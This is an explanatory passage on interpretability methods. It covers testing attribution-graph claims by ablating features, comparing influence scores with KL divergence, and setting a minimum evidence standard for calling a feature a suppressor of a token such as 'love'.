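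If a feature has a negative edge to a logit, turning the feature down and freezing everything after it has to raise the logit. An experiment is more informative when it tests effects that pass through intermediate features. Suppose the graph shows that feature K inhibits feature R, and R promotes an apology. Turning down K will raise R's input almost automatically, so the test is whether the apology becomes more likely.

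Ameisen and colleagues tested their 18-layer model on 20 prompts, ablating each feature in the graph and measuring the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it. A feature's influence score, which counts all routes through the graph, predicted this divergence best. The direct edge to the logit came second, and the feature's activation third. So a graph's indirect routes contain information about which features matter.

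This result, like the rank correlation of 0.72 for one feature's influence on another, concerns only the size of the effects, so a strong suppressor and a strong promoter could fit the prediction equally well. Few pairs of features in the published examples had a large influence score and no ablation effect, or the reverse, but the analysis doesn't show how often a negative edge corresponds to inhibition in the real model.

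Ameisen and colleagues ran a further test that gives some information about direction. They made the same change in the original model and in the simplified model behind the graph, then compared how the internal vectors changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. The squared error was about 0.4 of the size of the change. The errors compounded over the layers, and the predicted size of the change became much less reliable than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the simplified model freezes the normalisation scale.

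With a cosine similarity of 0.8 for a whole vector, many individual features can still change in the wrong direction. It also suggests that a graph predicts the effect of a feature near the output better than that of a feature many layers earlier, whose influence has more chances to deviate from the prediction. Features that were inactive on the original prompt may also become active and reduce the change.

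Ameisen and colleagues checked the signs of effects in their case studies, and most were as expected. But these tests usually changed whole groups of features, and the researchers chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A fairer test of suppression would fix the layers in advance, record the predicted sign for every feature and target, and count how often ablation confirms it. Random features should go through the same procedure, including any search for the best layers.

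### The minimum evidence for the label

A feature may have a narrower role than its label implies, so testing it on new prompts requires care. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A feature that suppresses "during" may be equally specific. If it is inactive on a new prompt, it hasn't failed the test, but its label should specify the contexts in which it applies.

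For a claim such as "this node suppresses *love*", a reasonable minimum is:

1. The researcher turns the node down to a stated value, preferably zero, and lets the rest of the model respond. The logit of "love" rises relative to a reference chosen in advance.
2. The rise is larger than the rises from most sets of random nodes that are active on the same prompts and match the node in number, layer and approximate influence. The random nodes get the same search over strengths and layers.
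3. The rise remains when the normalisation scale is held fixed, and it agrees with a proposed route from the node to "love".
4. The result recurs on new prompts where the node is active and "love" would be a plausible continuation without it.

If turning the node up lowers "love" more than turning up matched random nodes does, that adds support for the label, but it can't replace the ablation test. If ablation has little effect because another component takes over, the researcher needs to show this by holding that component fixed or ablating both, and should then claim only that the node suppresses "love" directly. If the only evidence is a negative edge on one prompt, the node has a negative direct contribution to "love" on that prompt, and calling it a suppressor is still a hypothesis.
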